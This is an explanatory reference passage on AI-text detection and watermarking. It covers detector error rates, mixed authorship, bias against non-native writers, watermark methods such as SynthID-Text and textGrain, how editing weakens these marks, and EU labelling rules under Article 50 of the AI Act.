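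The research institute Epoch AI tested the three commercial detectors on human writing from before ChatGPT. The Decoder reports that Epoch used 495 passages by 99 authors and that Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of them. Each detector missed at most 0.7% of the text that models wrote from simple prompts. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, 2026) found no false positives when they ran Pangram and GPTZero on 306 scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

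Other researchers report much higher rates. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, recruited 99 people to write essays and scientific texts in an editor that recorded every change. They wrote some texts alone and others with a model that could continue or revise their work. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had models make very small edits to human texts, then ran detectors on them. Karr and colleagues had a model improve the prose of their abstracts. The table shows the share of texts counted as human in each study that each detector flagged.

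| Test | Texts treated as human | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | 0.0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Passages in six genres, before 2020 | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Epoch AI | Blogs, fiction and science, before ChatGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Karr and colleagues | Abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Dycke and colleagues | Texts less than half machine-written | 15.5% | 11.5% |
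| Saha and Feizi | Human texts after a model's very small edits | 42.6% | 64.7% |
| Karr and colleagues | The 2013–2015 abstracts after a model's revision | 64.4% | 37.6% |

The first four rows contain text written without any modern model, and the last three include text that a model helped write. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what should count as machine-written. If a detector flags an abstract whose sentences a model has polished, calling the flag a false positive assumes that the author is still the writer. A university that bans all AI help would consider the same flag correct.

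The study by Dycke and colleagues shows how much this choice matters. They counted a text as machine-written if a model had produced at least half its tokens, and treated a detector's verdict of "mixed" as flagging the text as machine-written. Their published scores imply that 148 of the 362 texts counted as human. Participants had written 95 of these alone and the other 53 with a model available. GPTZero flagged 11.5% of the 148 (17 texts) and Pangram 15.5% (23 texts), so all of these "false" positives could have contained some machine writing. That isn't possible for the eight free detectors in the study, which each flagged between 60% and 100% of the 148, because at most 53 contained any machine writing.

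The results for untouched text are convincing because separate groups got them with different kinds of writing. GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access and Pangram gave Visokay and colleagues free credits, but Jabarian and Imas report no financial ties and reached similar results. Still, the true rate of false flags could plausibly be as high as 1% after none were found in 306 abstracts, or as high as about 0.15% after none were found in 1,992 passages.

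### Mixed authorship

Many institutions let people use a model to correct their language but not to supply their ideas. This rule is hard to enforce with a detector because both uses leave the model's wording in the text.

Dycke and colleagues had records of what each participant had asked the model to do, so they could test a rule of this kind sentence by sentence. They used F1, a score that combines the share of machine writing caught with the share of flags that are correct, where 1 is perfect. GPTZero scored 0.91 and Pangram 0.93 at identifying texts that were at least half machine-written. The two detectors scored 0.26 and 0.25 when the task was to flag AI sentences unless the participant had asked only for language polishing. The two kinds of AI sentence differ in what the participant requested, and the finished text doesn't contain the request.

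Peer review raises the same problem, since some conferences let reviewers polish their reports with a model. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) concludes that enforcing such a policy with current detectors would penalise too many reviewers who had followed it. Under a complete ban, the detectors would miss some forbidden polishing, since Pangram classed 74.7% of polished human reviews as human and GPTZero classed 10.5% as human.

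Pangram flagged polished reviews at a lower rate than the other detector, but flagged Karr and colleagues' revised abstracts at a higher rate. The amount of editing and the version of each detector probably both matter. Karr and colleagues asked for at least some changes and for prose that sounded more human, which goes well beyond fixing grammar. Their rates therefore apply to substantial rewriting and may overstate the risk to someone who only had a model correct a few verbs. Saha and Feizi's much smaller edits still caused many flags, though their study tested detector versions from early 2025 or before.

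Recent published work is harder to interpret because nobody knows how its authors wrote it. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025 in Karr and colleagues' sample, including 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Abstracts with more long and academic words tended to score higher, and the researchers warn that people in the humanities may be flagged more often. But Pangram flagged none of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Style alone therefore can't explain theology's later rate unless the style has changed, and a good part of that rate probably reflects use of models.

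People who try to hide machine writing may be less likely to be caught than those who use a model openly. Karr and colleagues put the model-written abstracts through a commercial program that disguises machine text, and Pangram and GPTZero then each missed at least 96% of them. In Jabarian and Imas's test of a different program a year earlier, GPTZero missed about half or more of the disguised text in most cases, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages. Detection therefore depends on both the disguising program and the detector, and both keep changing. Detection rates also fell sharply in Epoch AI's test when models had samples of a particular author's writing to imitate.

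Karr and colleagues recommend that universities treat a detector's score as weak evidence and also look at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the student's own explanation of the work. A revision history can show whether a student developed an argument over several days or pasted it in at once. Students can fake a history, but this takes more effort than running an essay through a rewriting program.

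### When edits to human text cause false flags

Researchers usually test a detector's robustness by altering machine text and checking whether the detector still recognises it, while leaving the human text used for comparison unaltered. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, altered both kinds of text. They ran nine free detectors on two collections of text, setting each detector's cut-off to flag 1% of unaltered human documents.

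Some alterations caused the detectors to flag nearly all human documents as machine-written. In the worst cases, one detector flagged 98% of the altered human documents in the first collection, and two detectors flagged all 1,440 in the second. These alterations did not change how the page looked, so a person whose document had picked them up from other software would not know why a detector had flagged it.

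The usual test alters only the machine-written text, so a detector that gives high scores to anything altered appears to improve. This happened when Shill and Nandi tested one detector based on predictability. Its AUROC rose from 0.75 on unaltered text to 0.996 when they altered only the machine text. When they altered both kinds, it fell to 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When they replaced the language model inside Fast-DetectGPT with the larger pair its makers recommend, it ranked unaltered text more accurately but flagged 99.9% of altered human documents, up from 2%.

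Spelling mistakes and alternative spellings caused far fewer false positives, with a rate of 2% or below for every detector on the first collection. Paraphrasing human text with a model raised the rate to as much as 20%, which is consistent with the results on polished writing. A simple cleaning step reversed the invisible alterations and returned the worst-affected detector's false positive rate to 1%.

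Shill and Nandi did not test Pangram or GPTZero, and a commercial service may already clean text before scoring it. Their results are best read as a warning about free detectors that run on raw text, and about claims of robustness based on tests that altered only the machine-written text.

### Non-native writers

The best-known charge of bias comes from *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023), which found false positive rates above 60% on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. A likely reason is that people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable. Detectors that treat predictability as a sign of machine writing are therefore more likely to flag it.

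*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free detectors on a much larger collection of non-native writing. The collection contained 135,389 academic documents from an editing company, each in the author's original version and a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. The table shows the share of pre-ChatGPT documents that some of the detectors wrongly flagged at their standard settings.

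| Detector | Method | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Predictability | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Curvature | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | Two models | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These rates alone don't measure bias, because Park and colleagues had no comparable documents by native speakers, which the detectors might have flagged just as often. Comparing the versions is more useful, since only the English changes. If detectors penalised non-native English as such, correcting it should have reduced the flags. It clearly reduced them for MAGE but increased them for Fast-DetectGPT. Liang and colleagues' explanation therefore seems right for some detectors and wrong for others.

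The near-zero false-positive rate for Binoculars also depends on its setup. When Dycke and colleagues ran the same method with a different language model, it flagged every text they counted as human. An institution can't assume a method will keep its published error rate after such a change.

Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero, a leading commercial detector, had a higher false positive rate among international applicants or among people who had taken the English tests TOEFL or IELTS. The overall rate was so low that any remaining difference would affect few people. However, the applicants were competing for places on a demanding master's programme and probably wrote better English than many people who take these tests.

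Second-language writers still face a disadvantage even if a detector rarely flags unaided writing and has no bias against their English. They have more reason to ask a model for translation or correction, and the results on polished writing show that such help often triggers a flag. A university that permits language help but treats flags as proof of cheating will therefore accuse these students more often.

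### A theoretical limit and a reply

As models become better at imitating people, detection should get harder. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, expressed this as a limit on every possible detector:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Total variation distance (TV) measures how different two sources of text are, in this case a model and people. For any group of possible texts, such as all those that contain a certain phrase, there may be a difference between how often the model and how often people produce a text in that group. TV is the largest such difference across all possible groups. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often and 1 if they never produce the same text.

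The limit follows from the fact that the texts a detector flags are themselves one such group. The model can't produce texts in that group more often than people do by a margin greater than TV, so

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The true positive rate also can't exceed 1. The area under this ceiling, across all false positive rates from 0 to 1, is 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. If TV is 0.1, this area is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. At the same TV and a false positive rate of 1%, no detector could catch more than 11% of the machine text.

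The formula also gives the minimum TV for a given AUROC, and current results show that human and machine text are still far apart. Pangram separated the 2013–2015 abstracts from model-revised versions with an AUROC of 0.98, which requires a TV of at least 0.8 (0.5 + 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.98). So the limit doesn't explain today's main failures, but it could become important if developers trained models to write more like people, or if a user had a model imitate one author closely. TV depends on the human and machine texts being compared, so there is no single value for "AI text".

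Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector can use more than one sample. Small differences between human and machine text add up over many texts from the same source, or over one long text, and the total variation distance (TV) between the two collections approaches 1 as they grow. Suppose a feature appears in 55% of a model's posts and 45% of a person's. The feature barely helps to classify a single post, with an AUROC of 0.55. But if each account has 100 independent posts, the model's account will usually have about 55 with the feature and the person's about 45. Ranking accounts by this count gives an AUROC of about 0.92.

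Machine-written text is usually easier to recognise across many samples than in one. A platform looking for a network of fake accounts may have thousands of posts from one operator, so even faint patterns can help. The operator can weaken this evidence by using several models or changing the instructions, which makes the posts less alike. A teacher may have only one essay, and although a longer essay gives more evidence, it gives less than unrelated texts of the same total length would, because its sentences share a subject, a style and often a prompt.

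### Short texts, verse and code

Most poems and social media posts are short, so detectors have less evidence to work with. Jabarian and Imas found that, in passages of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human text and GPTZero up to 3.3%, depending on the genre. Originality.ai did not score some of the passages. The study had only 160 human passages of this length, so the rates for each genre are rough. Free detectors varied much more in Shill and Nandi's test. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of human documents, RADAR flagged 61% of human texts cut to 50 words. Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged few human texts at that length, but the share of machine text it caught fell from 72% to 32%.

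A four-line stanza often has only about 30 words, and Pangram's open model requires at least 50. Jabarian and Imas used no poems, and Shill and Nandi's overall figures combine poetry with seven other kinds of writing, so these error rates may not apply to poems, whether short or long. Rhyme and metre restrict word choice, which could make a person's verse look unusually predictable. Free verse often contains improbable words, whether a person or a model wrote it.

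A detector based on predictability is also likely to score famous poems as machine-like, because they appear many times in training data and models can predict them almost word for word. Dycke and colleagues discuss the reverse case, in which a model's output reproduces human text. When ChatGPT was asked for an imitation of Chaucer, it produced the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*, which Chaucer himself wrote. Whether a detector should flag that output depends on what the detector's user wants to know.

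Machine-written code is probably even harder to recognise, at least for methods based on predictability. The rules of a programming language fix many of the tokens, such as closing brackets, whether a person or a model writes the code, so those tokens give no evidence of authorship. If 150 of the 200 tokens in a short program are fixed, only 50 can provide any evidence. Two students who solve the same simple exercise correctly may also write almost identical programs without help from each other or from a model.

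Comments, variable names and design leave room for personal habits, so a long program should contain more evidence of who wrote it than a short one. But programmers often use tools that standardise the layout of their code, and many accept a model's suggestions line by line, so mixed authorship is normal. Jabarian and Imas, Dycke and colleagues, and Isley and colleagues all tested prose, so their error rates don't apply to code. A programming teacher who needs to know who did the work would learn more from the saved history of changes, or from asking the student to explain and modify the program.

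## Can a model mark its own text so that it can be traced?

A provider can mark its model's text by letting a secret key influence the choice of words, and a test with the same key can later find the pattern. The test can work well on a few hundred words of unedited prose, but it works poorly on short passages, code and rewritten text. By December 2026, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral had started marking some of their models' text. These marks can identify the company whose model produced the text but not the user, and people who run open-weight models can usually avoid them.

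### The green-list method

A detector that needs no mark relies on whatever differences already exist between human and machine writing. A watermark adds a difference on purpose, at the moment the program draws the next token. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the best-known method:

1. Before each new token, the program combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to split the vocabulary in two. A fraction γ of the tokens goes on a "green" list and the rest on a "red" one.
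2. The program raises the model's score for every green token by a fixed amount, δ.
3. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.
4. To test a text later, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens.

Raising a token's score by δ multiplies its weight by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ is 2. If "mug" and "bowl" are green in the earlier example of tea poured into a cup, mug, glass or bowl, their combined probability rises from 37.5% to about 82%. The green list changes with the preceding token, so the program doesn't favour "mug" everywhere.

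The mark has much less effect where one token is nearly certain. If "Paris" is red and has a 99% probability, and green tokens share a quarter of the remaining 1%, the mark raises the green tokens' combined probability only from 0.25% to 1.8%. A stricter rule, which *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) also describes, excludes red tokens, so the model could not write "Paris" whenever the word was red.

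The test compares the number of green tokens, g, with the number expected in unmarked text of T tokens:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation in the count. With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. If it contains 90, z is 40/6.12, or about 6.5. If each token's colour is independent of the others, chance alone would produce a count that high in fewer than one in a billion texts.

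The same 45% share in 25 tokens gives a z of only about 2.3. That share is 11 or 12 green tokens, a count that unmarked text would reach between 1% and 3% of the time. At this share, z grows with the square root of the length, so a text needs about 75 tokens to reach a z of 4. Short poems are therefore hard to mark, since a four-line stanza of 30 words has only about 43 tokens.

A provider can make the mark stronger, even in a short text, by using a smaller green list or a larger δ, but these restrictions may distort the writing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached an average z above 5 with as few as 35 tokens by using beam search, in which the program explores several continuations at once and keeps the most promising.

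### Google's SynthID-Text

The green list changes the model's probabilities, whereas other methods change only the source of the random draw. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a board game whose players use the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves still look random, but someone who knows pi can later recognise where they came from.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri et al., 2024, *Nature*) introduced SynthID-Text, Google's watermarking method. For each position, the program draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a number called a g-value. It then runs a knockout tournament in which the candidate with the higher g-value advances, and the winner becomes the next token. More rounds make the watermark stronger. The simplest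 detector recalculates the g-values of the tokens in a text and averages them.

In a simplified case with two candidates, each g-value is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the tea sentence, both draws produce the same token 34% of the time, so the tournament has no effect. When they differ, the winner has a g-value of 1 75% of the time. The average g-value is therefore about 0.66, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text. If one token has a probability of 99%, the two draws are nearly always the same and the average is only 0.505.

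Since a random key is as likely to favour one candidate as another, each token's average probability over all possible keys is the same as its original probability. Researchers call such methods distortion-free.

Google tested SynthID-Text on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses. It served a marked version to some users and found no statistically significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that Google ran this test itself, reported only totals, and used a setting designed to leave each response's quality unchanged. But the paper's own experiment, which used the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models and 500 prompts, also found no loss of quality in prose. Perplexity changed by 0.3%, and a judge model preferred the marked answer 50.1% of the time for one model and 51.5%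 for the other.

Their detection results were weaker. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test found the mark in 39% of 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports that SynthID-Text was detectable in 89% of 200-token answers from another model, at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%. The test set-ups also differed, and Nemecek and colleagues used a simple average of g-values rather than the trained detector that Google also supplies, so a detection rate measured on one model is a poor guide to the rate on another.

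Faster text generation can also weaken a mark. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them, replacing some. In the test by Sander and colleagues, speculative decoding reduced detection of SynthID-Text from 89% to 50% because some tokens no longer matched the main key.

### The randomness a mark uses up

A provider that always uses the same key makes repeated answers to a prompt more alike. OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, limits this effect. Xiang Li, the first author of its technical report, explained the effect to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, with a sentence about the weather that could end in "warm" or "cold" with equal probability. Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The two words remain equally likely when averaged over all keys, but a provider that always uses one key would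 get the same word 70% of the time.

This choice had 1 bit of entropy before the mark and has about 0.88 bits once the key is fixed, so the key removes 0.12 bits. Sander and colleagues prove that a distortion-free mark can't yield more evidence per token than the entropy it removes. A false match rate of one in 1,000 takes about 10 bits of evidence (log₂ 1,000), so a text would need roughly 84 choices like this one. Most real sentences also contain many words that leave the model less choice, so the text would need to be longer.

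The companies' published comparisons tend to favour their own methods. OpenAI found that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text. Meta rated TextSeal2 about equal to textGrain in ordinary generation and better with speculative decoding. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, from December 2026, reports detecting 91% to 95% of marked 256-token responses at a 0.1% false positive rate, ahead of all three rivals. These results show that good detection is possible under laboratory conditions, but they don't establish which method is best.

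### Watermarks in code

Code leaves little room for a watermark because many of its tokens are fixed. When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, many users expected it to damage the code that Claude wrote. Nemecek and colleagues tested both whether a watermark can be detected in code and whether it makes the code worse. They used the public version of SynthID-Text on 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. In the table, an AUROC of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing.

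| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked programs that passed their tests | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unmarked programs that passed their tests | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| AUROC for prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUROC for code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The watermark lowered correctness by about three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other, but the detector could hardly find it. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark. Most programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens. A large program would give a detector more text to analyze.

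Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for code that marks and tests only high-entropy tokens. According to Nemecek and colleagues, putting a green-list mark on every token reduced the share of programs that worked, and marking only high-entropy tokens recovered most of the loss.

Leaving out the fixed tokens also makes the test more sensitive. In the earlier example of a program with 150 fixed tokens out of 200, suppose the mark raises the green share of the other 50 from 25% to 60%. Counting all 200 tokens gives about 67.5 green ones and a z of 2.9, while counting only the 50 open ones gives 30 and a z of 5.7. The tester must first work out which positions were open, for example by running a language model over the code.

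Anthropic takes a similar approach with Claude. It does not mark tokens where a different choice would break the code, but it can mark them where the choice is arbitrary, as in comments. If a student deletes a marked comment, the mark is little help to a programming teacher.

### When unmarked text matches the key

In principle, a watermark has an advantage over detectors that need no mark, because the provider can calculate how often unmarked text would match by chance. But the usual calculation averages over all possible keys, while a provider may use only one. If nine keys in ten never flagged human text and the tenth flagged 10% of it, the average would be 1%, but a provider using the tenth key would wrongly flag ten times as much human text as it expected.

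Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, tested 1,000 keys for each of several methods on human and other unmarked text. With the green-list method, on the collection of text where it did worst, 14.7% of keys had a false positive rate above 1.5%, although the test was set for 1%. One reason is that some word pairs are very common, so a key that happens to put many of the words that usually follow "the" on the green list will raise the count of green-list words in almost any English text.

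A much stricter cut-off solves this problem for most methods. If the false positive rate averaged over all keys is at most 0.0025%, then no more than 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, because a larger share would push the average over the limit (0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025%). With this cut-off, Dao and colleagues found no key with a rate above 1.5% for any method they could apply it to. The green-list test still caught 99.3% of marked passages of about 1,000 tokens, down from 99.8%. The loss was greater for short passages.

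This remedy does not work for SynthID-Text's trained detector, which has no theoretical error rate, so its operator has to set the cut-off using a sample of unmarked text. When Dao and colleagues set the cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary web pages, the detector wrongly flagged more than a third of unmarked Python code on average. They used published versions of the method and could not inspect the detectors that Google and Anthropic run. Still, a provider should not rely on a cut-off set with prose when checking code.

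### Editing and translation

In OpenAI's own tests, edits sharply reduced detection of its textGrain watermark. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found about 80% of unedited 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1%. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics. In another test with 400-token passages, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

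Detection falls faster than the share of unchanged words because the test at each position depends on the preceding tokens as well. Dao and colleagues describe both textGrain and SynthID-Text as using the previous four. If edits fall at random on a share e of the tokens, the share of positions where all five tokens remain intact is

(1 − e)⁵

This is 59% after one-tenth of the tokens change and 24% after one-quarter of them change. With a single preceding token, as in the green-list method, it would be 81% and 56%. But using more preceding tokens reduces false matches from common phrases, so a provider has to balance resistance to editing against the risk of wrongly flagging human text.

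The choice of watermarking method may affect whether a mark can be detected after heavy editing. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, compared textGrain in theory with Gumbel-max, an older distortion-free method. For a 10,000-token text in which the model always gave its most likely token a probability of 90%, their formulas imply, ignoring constants, that the textGrain mark needs to survive at about 10% of positions to be detectable, compared with about 3% for Gumbel-max. Gumbel-max has this advantage only with a more sophisticated detector than one that adds up the scores, and the results apply strictly only to very long texts.

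Translation damages a mark more than light editing does. Nemecek and colleagues cite research in which a mark did not survive translation, and other work in which paraphrasing by a second model greatly weakened it. However, if the translator is a marked model, the translation gets a new mark. Anthropic confirms that this happens with Claude, because the model chooses every word. If an author writes an article in Polish and has Claude translate it, the English version could therefore be identified as Claude's work.

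Nemecek and colleagues also describe a theoretical argument that no watermark can both preserve a text's quality and be impossible to remove. A mark with few false positives must leave most good versions of a text unmarked, so someone who can keep changing the text and can tell whether it is still good should eventually reach an unmarked version. The argument depends on both abilities and doesn't cover how much work removal would take. It rules out a permanent mark, but not one that takes more effort to remove than a spammer or student would be willing to make.

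Some people want tools that remove watermarks. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a program that claimed to remove Claude's watermark had collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

### Forged and misleading marks

Someone who obtained a provider's secret key could mark text that the provider's model did not write. A false mark like this could do more damage than a missing one, because it could lead people to blame the wrong author or company.

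Keeping the key secret helps prevent forgery but stops outsiders from running the test. TextSeal2 uses two keys as a compromise. The provider can publish one, which lets anyone run a weaker test, and keep the other secret for a full test that can detect tampering with the public signal. Nemecek and colleagues describe other methods in which people can use a public key to verify a mark but not to create one.

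A genuine mark can also mislead. Anthropic states that its test can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, so a person's own argument may carry the mark after Claude rewrites it. Proofreading is less of a problem because the model mostly copies the person's words and makes few word choices that could carry the mark.

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *TextSeal* that a model trained on another model's marked text learns to reproduce some of the pattern. A provider can use this to detect unauthorised copying of its model. But the mark may then also appear in text that the provider's model didn't write, which makes it weaker evidence of where a particular passage came from.

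### Is it enough to catch careless users?

Li accepts that textGrain won't catch carefully rewritten text, and thinks it is mainly useful for discouraging people from copying a model's output and spreading it unchanged, which many do. The ICML conference caught 398 reviewers with phrases it had planted to enforce its ban on models, but its survey suggested that many more had broken the ban, so catching careless users can still miss most of the misuse.

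Spam and influence operations are easier to catch than single essays because their many texts can be tested together, as with detectors that need no mark. Suppose an account publishes 50 posts of 30 tokens each, and editing has reduced the green share to 30%, against an expected 25%. One post is almost no evidence of a mark, but all 1,500 tokens together give a z of about 4.5. This works only if the posts come from the same provider's model and are not near-copies, since the test would wrongly count repeated phrases as new evidence.

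The person who receives the text also needs access to a detector. OpenAI offers its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. Li argues that with unlimited access, people could keep editing a text until the detector no longer found the mark. But the restriction also prevents most teachers and editors from checking for careless copying, which the mark is best at revealing.

### Searching the provider's logs

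Current watermarks can link text to a provider but are not meant to identify its customers. Anthropic states that Claude's watermark carries no information about the user or the conversation. But a provider could identify customers by giving each one a separate key or by encoding an account number in the pattern. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outsider can check how Anthropic assigns its keys, so users have to trust the company's statement.

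A provider could also trace text without a watermark by storing what its models write and searching those records for a match. According to the newsletter writer mvidmar, the second draft of the EU's code of practice called for central logging or fingerprinting alongside watermarks and file metadata. A fingerprint is a compressed record that lets the provider check for a match without keeping the whole text.

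Searching a log of a model's past outputs could work where watermarks fail. A search can match a program to its stored copy even if every token in it was predictable, and a search that compares meaning could recognise a paraphrase. But such a search will also find short, common answers that many people could have written. The number of false matches grows with the size of the log. If two unrelated texts had a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, a search through 10 billion stored answers would produce about ten false matches.

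Storing the model's answers puts privacy at much greater risk than using a watermark that every user shares. The store would contain replies to medical questions, draft contracts and unpublished code, which a thief or a court could obtain. If the provider kept account details with each answer, a match would identify the customer. Even a search that returned only yes or no could let somebody confirm that another person had discussed a particular text with the model. Deleting the records after a few weeks would limit these risks, but the provider could no longer trace older text.

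### Open-weight models

Log searches and most watermarks do not work for an open-weight model that someone runs privately. The provider never sees the output, and the user controls the program that draws each token and can leave out the marking step. The researchers in the German phishing trial ran open-weight models on their own machines, and OpenAI reports that Chinese influence operators prefer to do the same. A watermark in ChatGPT or Claude would not identify text produced this way.

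One possible answer is to put the mark in the model's weights. GaussMark, one of the methods that Dao and colleagues tested, makes small random changes to some of the weights and uses the pattern of changes as its key. Testing whether a text reflects those changes requires the original model. The test detected 99.4% of marked passages of about 1,000 tokens at the ordinary cut-off and 89.4% at the stricter one. Users can't easily switch off this mark, but unmarked models that people have already downloaded will stay unmarked.

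### Who marks text in late 2026

Text watermarks have spread quickly since 2025. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) found that only one of seven developers, Google, was using one. OpenAI had built one but not released it. According to the November edition, OpenAI's reasons were that people could get round the mark and that it might stigmatise non-native English speakers. Since then, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark generated text.

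| Provider | Method | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Text from Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Text from Claude models released after 2 August 2026, worldwide, with older models to follow |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex text for eligible users in the EU, in a rollout announced in October 2026; optional for business customers using its programming interface |
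| Mistral | Keyrings | Text from its assistant Vibe, since 2 December 2026; optional through its programming interface |

Anthropic's mark also covers its programming interface, its coding tool Claude Code and partners' cloud services, according to InfoQ (2026). The company applies it worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives 2 December as the EU's deadline for marking older models. Mistral started marking text that day but does not mark source code, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben*.

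Meta has published the code for TextSeal and TextSeal2, but Sander and colleagues don't report that Meta's own products use TextSeal. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), OpenAI still calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

Each provider has its own keys, and there is no shared test. Someone who wants to know whether any of the four companies' models wrote a text would need access to four detectors. If each detector had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, about 3.9% of human-written texts would match at least one (1 − 0.99⁴). If none matched, the text could have come from a person, an unmarked model or a marked model whose output someone had rewritten.

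## What must be labelled by law, and do labels work?

As of December 2026, companies that offer text-generating AI in the European Union must mark most of the longer text it writes so that software can detect it. Publishers there must visibly label machine-written text only if it concerns matters of public interest and nobody has properly reviewed it. China requires labels on more kinds of text, while American law mostly targets particular deceptive uses. In the most direct experiment, telling readers that AI wrote a message did not make it less persuasive. Labelling rules are more useful for holding businesses to account than for stopping fraudsters, who will ignore them.

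### Marks, labels and notices

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act creates three duties for text, which the European Commission's *Article 50* sets out in their current form.

| Duty | Who must act | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | Provider | Put a machine-readable mark in generated text and make it detectable | Standard editing, or changes that are not substantial |
| Label | Deployer | Tell readers that AI generated or altered a published text on a matter of public interest | Human review or editorial control, if somebody holds editorial responsibility |
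| Notice | Provider | Design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |

The Act defines a provider more broadly than this reference does elsewhere. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name, so a shop that builds a customer-service chatbot can be a provider, just as OpenAI can. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Act does not cover someone who posts AI content on social media in a personal capacity, but it does cover someone who regularly earns money from it.

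Breaking any of these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

All three duties took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment passed in July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, but did not delay the labelling or notice duties. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were postponed for longer and will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028.

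### Long prose needs a mark, but code does not

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give its reading of the law, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. The marking duty applies whether or not the output is published, so it can cover a private email as well as a news article. Summaries and substantial rewrites must be marked, but grammar corrections and translations are exempt, which spares many people who use a model for help with a second language.

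Source code needs no mark, even though it is text. The Commission reasons that marks should help people recognise machine-made content, and code is meant for a computer to run. Comments that are an integral part of the code may also be exempt. An agent's web requests and other actions that nobody is meant to read are exempt too. The marking duty therefore hardly affects malware, surveillance software or agents that break into networks.

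A voluntary code of practice gives providers a recognised way to comply. Its first draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), left open how to mark software code and very short texts. The final version, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), normally requires both a watermark and signed information attached to the file. Plain text that people copy and paste can't carry attached information, so it needs only a watermark.

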